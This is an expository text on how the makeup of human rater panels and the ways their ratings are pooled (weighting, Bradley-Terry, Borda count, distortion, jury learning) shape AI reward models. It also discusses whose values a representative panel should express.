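Suppose a panel of 40 includes two raters from a community that makes up 20% of the population. They are 5% of the panel, so each should get a weight of 4 (20% divided by 5%). The other 38 raters are 95% of the panel but represent 80% of the population, so each should get a weight of about 0.84.

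If both raters from the community and half of the other 38 prefer a response, its unweighted support is 21 out of 40, or 52.5%, and its weighted support is 60%. If one of the two community raters changes her mind, weighted support falls by ten percentage points to 50%. A change of mind by one of the other 38 would move it by about two points.

Weighting therefore makes the result less stable. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise answer. Leslie Kish's standard formula divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights:

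- The total weight is 2 × 4 + 38 × 0.84 = 40.
- The sum of the squared weights is 2 × 16 + 38 × 0.71 = 59.
- The effective sample size is 40² / 59, or about 27.

The 40 raters the developer paid for give estimates only as precise as 27 raters would. On a question that divides the population evenly, the standard error grows from 7.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

Whether weighting is worthwhile depends on how much the community differs from everyone else. If 60% of its members and 50% of other people prefer a response, 52% of the population prefers it, but the unweighted panel would show 50.5% on average. Weighting removes that 1.5-point error but adds more than 1.5 points of random error. For a single comparison, weighting makes this panel more accurate overall only if the gap between the community and everyone else is wider than about 36 points. Even the gap between Black and white raters on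 the lynching conversation was slightly narrower than that.

Weighting looks better over thousands of comparisons, because random errors partly cancel out and a consistent bias does not. But the same two people represent the community in every comparison, so if both happen to be unusually religious or hard to offend, weighting gives their unusual judgments four times the influence each time. Recruiting eight people from the community at the start would give every rater a weight of 1 and keep the effective sample size at 40.

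### Differences that weighting misses

Weighting can correct only for what the developer has recorded. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), which tried to combine the public's wishes with experts' knowledge, recruited Americans on Prolific to match the country's adults by gender, age and political party. The participants matched fairly closely on those characteristics, but 31% were Protestant, compared with 46% of the public, and 6% were Hispanic, compared with 19%. They were also more optimistic about AI than the public.

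Suppose 70% of Protestants and 40% of other people prefer a reply that mentions faith to one that doesn't. In the population, 54% would prefer the reply that mentions faith, but on a panel with too few Protestants, only 49% would, reversing the majority. Weighting by gender would not help, because Protestants are underrepresented among both the men and the women on the panel. Weighting by party might help a little, since party and religion are related in the United States.

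Researchers can also ask raters about their religion and weight by it, but this works only if the Protestants on the panel resemble the Protestants who aren't on it. Someone who rates AI responses online may be more comfortable with technology than others at her church. Few censuses record attitudes toward technology, so researchers usually can't use census data to correct for that difference.

Each added characteristic also divides the panel into smaller cells. Two genders, six age bands and ten countries make 120 combinations, so a panel of 40 leaves at least 80 empty. Even PRISM's 1,500 participants would average fewer than two per cell across two genders, six age bands and their 75 countries. Weighting can't fill an empty cell, because it only changes how much each participant's answers count. If none of InstructGPT's contractors was over 64, as the survey suggests, no weighting could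 have brought older people's views into its data.

Pollsters often avoid empty cells by matching each characteristic separately, a method called raking. A panel could then have the right share of women and the right share of East Asians but no East Asian women, and raking would leave it unchanged. This would matter for the DICES ratings, where race and gender had clear effects only in combination. Pollsters can also use a statistical model to estimate the missing group's answers from those of similar groups. But the estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and it may be badly wrong if East Asian women differ from both East Asian men and other women.

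### Many ratings from few raters

InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts, but only 40 people supplied most of those rankings, covering roughly 800 prompts each. Usually only one person ranked the responses to a given prompt. If that person dislikes being lectured, her dislike will appear in hundreds of rankings.

The design effect measures how much this repetition reduces the information in the data. Suppose that each rater gives *m* ratings, and that lasting differences between raters account for a share *ρ* of the variation in ratings. Averaging a rater's answers cancels out much of what varies from item to item, but leaves her lasting tendencies untouched. The formula is

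design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

and dividing the total number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings they are worth. In the table, *ρ* is 0.1. That is an assumption, but it is close to the 11% for individuals in Barrett and colleagues' judgments of wrongdoing.

| Raters | Ratings each | Total ratings | Design effect | Worth in independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
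| 40 | 800 | 32,000 | 80.9 | 396 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | 160.9 | 398 |
| 80 | 400 | 32,000 | 40.9 | 782 |
| 400 | 80 | 32,000 | 8.9 | 3,596 |

Doubling the number of ratings each person gives adds as much information as two independent ratings, while spreading the same total number of ratings over twice as many raters nearly doubles the information. However many ratings they give, 40 raters can't provide more information than 40 / 0.1 = 400 independent ratings. In the panel with two raters from an under-represented community, those two could supply 1,600 ratings in total and provide only about as much information as 20 independent ones.

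These figures apply to how the population leans overall, such as whether it prefers blunt or gentle advice. They would be too pessimistic for a question on which raters hardly differ, such as which of two summaries contains a false date. *ρ* is close to zero for such a question, and 40 careful raters may be plenty.

Ranking adds to the repetition. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Many of these follow from the others, since someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. When OpenAI shuffled the comparisons as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned its training examples too closely to predict new ones well. Keeping each prompt's comparisons together solved the problem.

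Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested what happens when researchers overlook that the same raters judge many items. They simulated two AI models, one that matched human raters as well as possible and one with 30% of its answers randomly altered. They checked whether a significance test could detect a difference in how often the two models matched the raters' most common verdict. With 5,000 ratings from DICES, the p-value was 0.019 if they drew each conversation's raters separately, but 0.045 if they kept the same raters throughout. In a data set of toxic comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings required from 500 to 2,500.

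Replacing people with an AI model creates a similar problem, because a single model may bring the same tendencies to every item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined models that score chatbots' answers. With one AI judge, the reliability of scores on MT-Bench, a well-known set of questions, could not exceed 0.6 out of 1, however many questions the researchers added. On three of the four question sets, two judges with 30 questions did better than one judge with unlimited questions. The exact limits are less certain, because they rose when the researchers considered only six newer judges instead of all nine.

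### How many raters each item needs

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reviewed experiments from a major 2019 conference in which people scored the output of language systems. It found that 57% used three ratings per item. Pandita and colleagues report that such small numbers are still common.

The number of raters a panel needs depends on how much they agree. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI systems' ability to draw, used a standard formula to decide how many people should rate each drawing. If *r* is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same drawings, the average rating reaches a reliability of 0.75 with 3 × (1 − *r*) / *r* raters, rounded up. That means 3 raters for a correlation of 0.5, 12 for 0.2, and 27 for 0.1. The formula should also apply to ratings of rudeness or harm, and people may well agree less about those than about drawings.

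Recent simulations support collecting even more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, using fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each can make a comparison between two models more reproducible. Pandita and colleagues got most of their best results on DICES with 40 to 100 ratings per conversation.

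Their results don't support a general rule, though. In the data set of toxic comments, one rating per comment was often best when the total number of ratings was small. When the aim was to match the whole spread of raters' answers on DICES, the smallest successful design used 1,000 ratings at 100 per item, which covers only ten conversations. That may be enough to detect that a model's answers are noisy, but ten conversations can't cover race, politics, religion and the other topics on which groups might disagree.

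Reliability means only that another panel from the same pool would give a similar average. Twelve young graduates may give very reliable ratings of a joke about pensioners without reflecting what pensioners think of it. A panel can include a group's views only if at least one member of that group rates the item. If a group makes up 20% of a large pool, three randomly chosen raters will include nobody from it 51% of the time, and five will 33% of the time. It takes 14 raters to bring this below 5%.

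In the panel where only two of the 40 raters come from the group, about 85% of items would have no rater from the group if three people rated each item, and 95% would have none with a single rater per item, OpenAI's usual number. A developer could still give those two raters' answers four times the weight, but weighting can't add the group's answers to items that neither of them rated.

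## How pooling turns disagreeing ratings into one score

Even when every group rates every item, a developer still has to combine the answers. Most reward models do this with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response x to response y is

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x))).

Here r(x) is the score of response x. During training, the developer adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

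The model gives each response a single score, as if all raters shared the same preferences apart from some randomness. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say the scores represent a "mythical user". Their criticism also applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on raters' choices without a separate reward model, because in their analysis it is equivalent to using one.

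### When the mix of raters decides the winner

Suppose members of group A prefer reply X to reply Y 60% of the time, and members of group B do so 20% of the time. If *a* is group A's share of the panel, the pooled rate is 0.6*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*), or 0.2 + 0.4*a*. A majority of the pooled ratings favor X only if group A makes up more than 75% of the panel.

| Group A's share | Choices for X | X's score minus Y's |
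|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 70% | 48% | −0.08 |
| 75% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 52% | +0.08 |
| 100% | 60% | +0.41 |

At 70%, the pooled rate is 48%. A panel of almost indifferent raters would produce the same rate and scores, so the reward model's scores can't reflect group B's four-to-one preference for Y.

The mix decides the winner here because the groups differ in direction. If both favoured X, it would win with any panel.

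A small gap in scores can still have a large effect on behaviour. Developers usually train a system towards high scores but add a penalty, with weight λ, for moving far from its original behaviour. Training then ideally multiplies the original odds of giving Y rather than X by exp(gap / λ), where the gap is Y's lead in score. With group A at 70% of the panel, the gap is 0.08. If the system originally gave the two replies equally often, a λ of 0.1 makes it give Y about 69% of the time, and a λ of 0.02 raises this to 98%. With group A at 80%, the same percentages apply to X. At the lower λ, replacing a tenth of the panel could therefore change which reply nearly every user sees.

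### Cut-offs

The panel's composition can also matter when groups differ only in degree. Suppose raters rate from 1 to 5 how harmful it would be to answer various requests, and a chatbot refuses any request whose average rating is above 3. Both groups rank the requests in the same order, but group A is stricter. For a question about opening a locked car, group A's average is 3.4 and group B's is 2.6.

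The pooled average is 2.6 + 0.8*a*, where *a* is group A's share of the panel, so the chatbot refuses if group A makes up more than half the panel. With 55% from group A, the average is 3.04 and the chatbot refuses. With 45%, it is 2.96 and the chatbot answers. The chatbot would refuse a more dangerous request, which the groups rated 4.6 and 3.8, with any mix of the two groups.

How often this happens depends on how many requests fall near the line. The gap here is 0.8 points, but the largest gap that Occhipinti and colleagues' figures imply, between Black and white raters of offensive comments, is only about 0.3. With a gap that small, composition would decide only the cases where the two groups' averages fall on opposite sides of the line, and most requests may be much safer or much more dangerous than those.

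### Strength of preference

A choice between two replies shows which one a rater prefers but not how strongly. Suppose 80% of people would gain 1 unit of welfare from reply X and 20% would lose 10. Average welfare would change by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. But if everyone chooses the reply that is better for them, X wins 80% of the comparisons.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' choices therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This is a minor convenience for most students, but some low-income students may not learn how they could afford college.

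Pooled ratings can hide how strongly a minority objects, even when people choose more consistently the more they care. The Bradley-Terry model, applied to each person separately, assumes that they do. Someone who gains 1 from X then chooses it 73% of the time, and someone who loses 10 almost never does. The pooled rate is 58.5%, so X still wins. If the minority lost only 5, the rate would be 58.6%, because they would still reject X almost every time.

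Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal how replies rank by average benefit if the data don't record who made each choice. Developers could instead ask raters how much each reply would help or harm them. Averaging those answers would recover the right ranking if people used the scale in the same way and answered honestly, but raters who wanted more influence could exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so ignoring how strongly people feel is sometimes an advantage.

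### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average rate at which each one beats the alternatives. With more than two responses, this ranking can differ from the majority's preference. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give any score to any response.

Suppose a chatbot has three possible replies to a grieving user. One mentions faith, one is warm and secular, and the third is a clumsier version of the secular reply. Religious raters, who make up 60% of the panel, rank them in that order. The other 40% put the warm secular reply first, the clumsy one second and the one about faith last. The table shows how often each reply wins.

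| Reply | Against faith | Against warm secular | Against clumsy secular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Warm secular | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy secular | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The warm secular reply gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the reply about faith. Without the clumsy reply, the reply about faith would have scored highest. The outcome therefore depends on which other replies the developer included, even ones that nobody ranks first.

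This also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the religious raters claimed to prefer the clumsy reply to the warm one, the warm reply's average would fall to 40%, the clumsy reply's would rise to 50%, and the reply about faith would win with 60%. Contractors who see one comparison at a time and don't know how others will answer probably rarely misreport. The risk seems greater in volunteer projects such as OpenAssistant, where contributors may care about the result and can talk to one another.

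Pooling works well when disagreement is random in the same way for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. If raters differ only because some are tired or occasionally misread a sentence, pooling cancels out their errors. Pooling becomes a problem when a group objects to a particular kind of response, as the secular raters do here.

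### Unanimous and majority preferences

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, tests voting rules against axioms that a reasonable rule should satisfy. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- *Pareto optimality* requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score.
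- *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores reproduce that ranking, provided the reward model is capable of producing it.

In the example of the grieving user, the scores violate the second axiom. The majority ranks the faith reply first, the warm secular reply second and the clumsy secular reply third, but the scores put the warm secular reply first. The scores still satisfy Pareto optimality, as they always do under the Borda count.

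Ge and colleagues show that both axioms can fail when the reward model is linear, meaning that it scores each response as a weighted sum of its features. The result covers Bradley-Terry training and a wide range of similar methods. An invented example shows how a model can go against a unanimous preference. Four replies differ in clarity and religious content. All raters like clarity, but they care far more about religious content, which 60% like and 40% dislike.

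| Reply | Clarity | Religious content | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devout | 0 | 4 | 0.35 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly clearer | 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Secular and clearest | 1 | −1 | −0.22 |

If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting weights are about 0.09 for religious content and −0.14 for clarity. The slightly clearer reply therefore scores below the plain one, although every rater prefers the clearer reply.

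The weight on clarity is negative because this helps the model fit the other comparisons. The devout reply beats the plain one 60% of the time, which requires a score gap of about 0.4. These replies differ by four units of religious content, so each unit can be worth only about 0.1. The plain reply also beats the secular one 60% of the time, which again requires a gap of about 0.4, but those two differ by only one unit. Penalising clarity makes up part of the shortfall.

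This theorem shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. The reward models in use have far more than two features and can learn new ones, so they can fit the choices more flexibly. Still, a developer who sees only the final scores would have no reason to suspect that the model had learned to penalise something everyone likes.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms and builds on the Copeland method, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in a majority vote. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, look for a solution that keeps the usual training. They treat written principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as the voters, and their results support choosing the comparison data more carefully. In the example above, clarity would have received a positive weight if the replies had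 covered every combination of high and low clarity with high and low religious content.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) takes it as obvious that the final ranking should agree with unanimous and majority preferences. There is a strong case for respecting unanimity but a weaker one for always respecting majorities, because in the earlier example the majority's choice lowered average welfare by 1.2 units.

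### How much welfare pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues use a method's distortion to measure how much welfare it can lose. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any system could achieve to the average benefit the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users could get, on average, half the benefit they might have had.

In the model, each person's benefit from a response ranges from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people choose the response that benefits them more. At β = 5, someone who would get a benefit of 1 from one response and 0 from another chooses the better one more than 99% of the time.

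Even then, the data can fail to show a large difference in benefit. Suppose one response gives 20% of users a benefit of 1 and the remaining 80% nothing, while each of the other responses gives that 80% a benefit of 0.1 and the 20% nothing. The first response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so users look indifferent. Yet its average benefit is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can reliably identify the better response. Several comparisons from each user could help in principle, because the same 20% of users would keep choosing the first response.

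Gölz and colleagues show that, with one comparison per user and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. Instead of scoring responses, it looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons.

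Standard pooled training has a weaker guarantee, with distortion of at most the square of the same expression, or about 6.4 at β = 5. For large β, its distortion can be at least twice that of Nash learning. When developers also limit how far the system may move from its original behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This is because the scores fit common comparisons well at the expense of rare ones, and the limit may force the system to choose between responses that raters seldom compared with each other.

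These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not claim that deployed systems lose this much. Nash learning also does little for minorities. In the example of the grieving user, it would always give the reply about faith, because that reply beats both others.

The same concern applies to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and Gölz and colleagues find that such rankings can depend heavily on which models users compare.

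### Keeping the disagreement

Developers could keep each rater's answer instead of storing one label per item. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two public preference data sets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. One of the two, HelpSteer2, originally included only the average of its raters' scores, but its developers later released the individual ratings. Xu and colleagues want other developers to do the same.

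The reward model then needs some way to use the extra information. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, each response has an average μ and a spread σ, and the probability that response a beats response b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If response a leads by one point, it wins 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when both are 2. A large spread is a sign that raters may disagree about a response.

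They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of rating scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot). The distributional models had no information about which instructions each rater had followed, but they still detected the inconsistency. In the version with an average and a spread, the responses explained 89% of the variance in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data.

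| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution in categories, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution in categories, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Average and spread, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |

The improvement came from caution, since the model that used the average of the distribution did worse than the standard one. The cautious models used the first percentile, near the bottom of each response's range. This is a sensible way to avoid dangerous answers, but it could let a small minority block harmless ones. If 5% of raters strongly objected to any mention of faith, a reply that mentioned it could lose even if the other 95% wanted it. The experiment also combined two sets of instructions, so it doesn't show how well the method handles disagreement between demographic groups.

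In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses, many of them offensive, to questions about gender. They trained seven small models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on the ratings. The table shows how much less toxic the models' responses became, as rated by GPT-4o-mini, another AI model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

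| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses it. But averaging also reduces the ratings to one label, and it did about as well as keeping every rating separate. The benefit may come mainly from using everyone's answers, whether or not the developer combines them.

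Majority voting may also have done poorly for a simpler reason. Each response had about three raters, who used a five-point scale and usually disagreed. Three raters often give three different answers, and two who disagree always tie. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, so their majority vote was often a random choice and did barely better than picking one rater. Keeping only unanimous items did worst partly because it discarded most of the data. In any case, less toxic responses are not necessarily more representative of the raters.

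### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer could maximise the score of the worst-off group instead of the average score. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed such a method, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. In the example where 80% of people gain 1 from X and 20% lose 10, it would reject X. Rejecting X also maximises average welfare.

But the rule ignores how many people benefit and by how much. If 99% of people gained 10 and the other 1% lost 0.1, it would still reject X. It requires comparing scores between groups, but choices alone don't show whether a score of 2 means the same to religious and secular raters. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups, because young religious women might fare badly even if young people, religious people and women each do well on average. Small groups' scores are the least certain, so the group that appears worst off may only have had an unlucky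 sample of raters.

Some methods minimise the largest training error of any group instead. This can go wrong when members of a group disagree with each other. Suppose group A is evenly split between replies X and Y, and 90% of group B prefer X. Group A's error is lowest when X and Y have equal scores, so the method scores them equally, even though X would please most of group B without going against the balance of opinion in group A.

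### Separate models for separate groups

Ali and colleagues also trained models on one group's ratings at a time, using equal amounts of data from the groups in each comparison. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic responses than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on the same scale. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on white participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'.

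Conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware, which is consistent with the last two results. When raters already find a response acceptable, training has less to correct, so ratings from stricter groups would be expected to produce larger changes in the model.

These effects are small. Averaging the ratings instead of taking the most common one reduced toxicity by 0.071, about twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. The groups' judgments also differed less than the reported percentages suggest. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did, but this is a difference in odds. If 50% of women called a response toxic, about 45% of men would. Members of the same group also disagreed considerably, so training a model on one group's ratings still combines different views.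 The experiment doesn't show whether each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings.

A system that knows which groups a user belongs to can also give different users different responses. Suppose half of users gain 1 from response X and nothing from response Y, and the reverse is true for the other half. Any system that treats everyone alike achieves an average benefit of 0.5, while one that gives each half the response it prefers achieves 1.

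But groups overlap, so six groups can produce up to 64 combinations of membership, and training a separate model for each combination would leave too little data for each. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead learn one mix of responses for each group and give each user a blend of the mixes for their groups. They prove that every group then gets the best worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for the population as a whole.

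The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The groups included people of different ages and genders, coffee experts and parents. The method used only one simulated choice from each person, and the researchers used other people's ratings to calculate how well it served each group. In a second test, an AI model played people of different ages, education and tastes and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The table gives the distortion for the worst-served group. Here, distortion compares the method's actual results with the best fixed mix of responses for that group, so 1 means the method did as well as that mix.

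| Method | Coffee | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mixes for groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method, one mix for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, both methods that learned one mix for everyone raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. They served the worst-off group less well than serving a coffee at random. This is direct evidence that pooling can help people on average while harming some of them, though only for coffee. The second test is weaker evidence about people because AI models playing demographic roles can exaggerate differences between groups, as Occhipinti and colleagues found. Brodkey and colleagues describe both tests as exploratory, and they had looked at the coffee data before choosing the groups.

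Small groups still require more data. Accuracy for a group depends on how many users belong to it, so a group that makes up 2% of users needs about ten times as many total users as one that makes up 20% to reach the same accuracy. The system also needs data on each user's groups, which may mean collecting information about religion or race that users would rather keep private.

Personalising responses to moral questions can harm people other than the user. If two people want different coffee, serving each their favourite harms nobody. But if a user wants help writing a message that its target would find abusive, a personalised response satisfies the user and leaves the target worse off. Even with a separate reward model for each group, the developer still has to decide whether to help.

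### Chosen juries

Jury learning, introduced by Gordon and colleagues in 2022, lets a developer choose whose judgments should count. A model learns to predict how individual raters would judge a new item. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, and the system combines the predicted judgments of raters who fit it. Ali and colleagues cite this work as evidence that modelling individual raters can recover minority views that a majority vote loses.

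In the DICES conversation about "the lynching tree", 70% of Black raters and 36% of white raters said the reply was "unsafe". At those rates, 53% of the votes from a jury of six Black and six white members would be expected to be "unsafe", compared with 42% from a jury of two Black and ten white members. The arithmetic is the same as for an ordinary panel, but the developer has to choose the proportions openly instead of accepting the mix of people who signed up to rate responses. A developer could also use different juries for different topics, for example by giving more seats to the people a conversation is about.

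A jury's verdict is only as good as the predictions of how its members would judge. Since models seem to learn little from demographic profiles, the method would need past ratings from each juror. Like weighting, it can't add the views of a group missing from the original panel.

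## Whether a representative panel would specify values

If a developer recruited a panel that matched the population in every relevant way and pooled its ratings without distortion, the result would show how that population would answer the developer's questions. But a specification of values is a description of how an AI system ought to behave, so the developer would still need a reason to think the system ought to do what the panel prefers.

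There are at least two possible reasons to use a panel, and they call for different panels. One is that the panel's answers are evidence. If a question has a right answer, many independent judges are more likely to find it than one. The other is fairness. People who have to live with a system arguably deserve a say in how it behaves, even if there is no right answer.

### Many judges and one right answer

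In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each judge independently has the same probability *p* of choosing the right one. For an odd number of judges *n*, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. Here *k* is the number of judges who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *n*. If three judges are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98% of the time.

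The theorem also implies that adding judges makes a panel worse when each judge is right less than half the time. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 judges is right about 2% of the time.

Shared errors weaken the theorem even when each judge is fairly reliable. Suppose the members of a group have a common upbringing that misleads them on a third of questions. Each member is right 20% of the time on those questions and 80% on the rest, or 60% overall. But the majority of a large panel from this group will be wrong on nearly all of those questions. The table shows how often the majority is right on such a panel, and on one drawn equally from five groups that are misled independently.

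| Panel | 5 judges | 105 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 68% | 98% | 100% |
| Five groups, errors shared within each | 68% | 78% | 79% |
| One group, errors shared | 65% | 67% | 67% |

This is a reason to recruit from many groups, but not in proportion to their size. A group that makes up 1% of the population may deserve as many seats as any other if its members make different mistakes. The argument from evidence doesn't support equal votes either. If errors are independent and neither answer is more likely in advance, the most accurate rule gives each vote a weight of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the judge's probability of being right. A judge who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five judges who are right 60% of the time.

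For moral questions, *p* is hard to know. A developer can check how often raters spot a false date by looking up the dates, but to check how often they are right about euthanasia, the developer would already have to know the answer.

Some evidence also suggests that unreliable ratings lean in one direction instead of cancelling out. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether training on raters' judgments, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), captures what raters value. The paper analyses PluriHarms, a data set in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

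If inconsistency were only random noise, the two halves should have had similar averages. But the difference between them doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale itself could produce part of the difference.

### Whom the panel should represent

The philosopher Iason Gabriel thinks the task of aligning AI with human values is to identify principles that people widely regard as fair, using a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). He argued in 2020 that this does not require finding the true moral theory. People who disagree about the principles may still accept the outcome of a fair process.

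This approach doesn't require anyone to know *p*. But a process has to be fair to a particular set of people, and the choice of that set can decide the outcome. In the World Values Survey, Australia averages 0.74 out of 1 on whether divorce is justifiable, and Pakistan, which has about nine times as many people, averages 0.15. Suppose a chatbot serves only these two countries and three quarters of its users are Australian. If users think like their compatriots, the pooled answer depends on which set of people is chosen, as follows.

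| Who counts | Australia's share | Pooled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 75% | 0.59 |
| The two countries equally | 50% | 0.45 |
| Everyone who lives in either country | 10% | 0.21 |

A panel could represent the system's users, who see its answers and rely on them, but this would leave out people who can't afford the system and people whom users ask about. Separate panels could instead represent the citizens of each country. This fits existing institutions, because a parliament can make rules for its own country, but a chatbot available in fifty countries might then need fifty sets of rules.

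A panel that represents everyone affected seems fairest, but who is affected changes with each request. Advice about a divorce affects the user's spouse and children, while advice about pesticides affects farm workers. A panel that represents all of humanity avoids this problem, but it would give India and China together about a third of the votes and would probably take a view of homosexuality that many Western users would reject.

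Huang and colleagues recommend that developers state which public they mean, so that they don't treat one public's values as universal. People can then object to the choice, though the recommendation doesn't settle which public to choose.

### Majorities and minorities

If the public doesn't decide how a chatbot answers moral questions, the developer's staff will. A small staff has no special claim to decide for millions of users, and its members may share blind spots. Awad and colleagues also make a practical case for consulting the public, arguing that even if ethicists agreed on how self-driving cars should resolve moral dilemmas, their work would be useless if citizens disliked the solution and refused to use the cars.

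Majority approval doesn't make an act right. Since about 2000, Canadians' average answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable has risen past the midpoint of the scale. If a panel's verdict made something right, homosexuality would have become justifiable in Canada when the average crossed the midpoint. Canadians who changed their minds presumably thought their earlier view had been mistaken.

A defender of panels could reply that a specification only needs to set out how a system should behave for now, among people who disagree. Laws do this too, and legislators can revise them. This is a good reply, but most legal systems also limit what a majority can impose on everyone else.

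Without such limits, the majority on even a perfectly representative panel can outvote a minority on the questions that concern the minority most. For example, 70% of Black raters and 36% of white raters called the chatbot's reply about "the lynching tree" unsafe. If Black raters had a seventh of the seats on a panel, about their share of the US population, and everyone else judged as the white raters did, only 41% of the panel would call the reply unsafe, so the majority would accept it.

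A developer using jury learning could give extra seats to the people an issue concerns, but this departs from equal representation, and someone has to decide who those people are. On abortion, for example, women, doctors and religious believers could all claim extra seats. The developer could instead put some protections outside the panel's control, as constitutions do with basic rights. The panel would then supply only part of the specification, and the protections would need a justification other than the panel's approval.

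### Whether ratings express considered values

These arguments assume that a rating expresses something the rater values. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many of them seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

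Ghafouri and colleagues found something similar in ratings of AI responses. They identified 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

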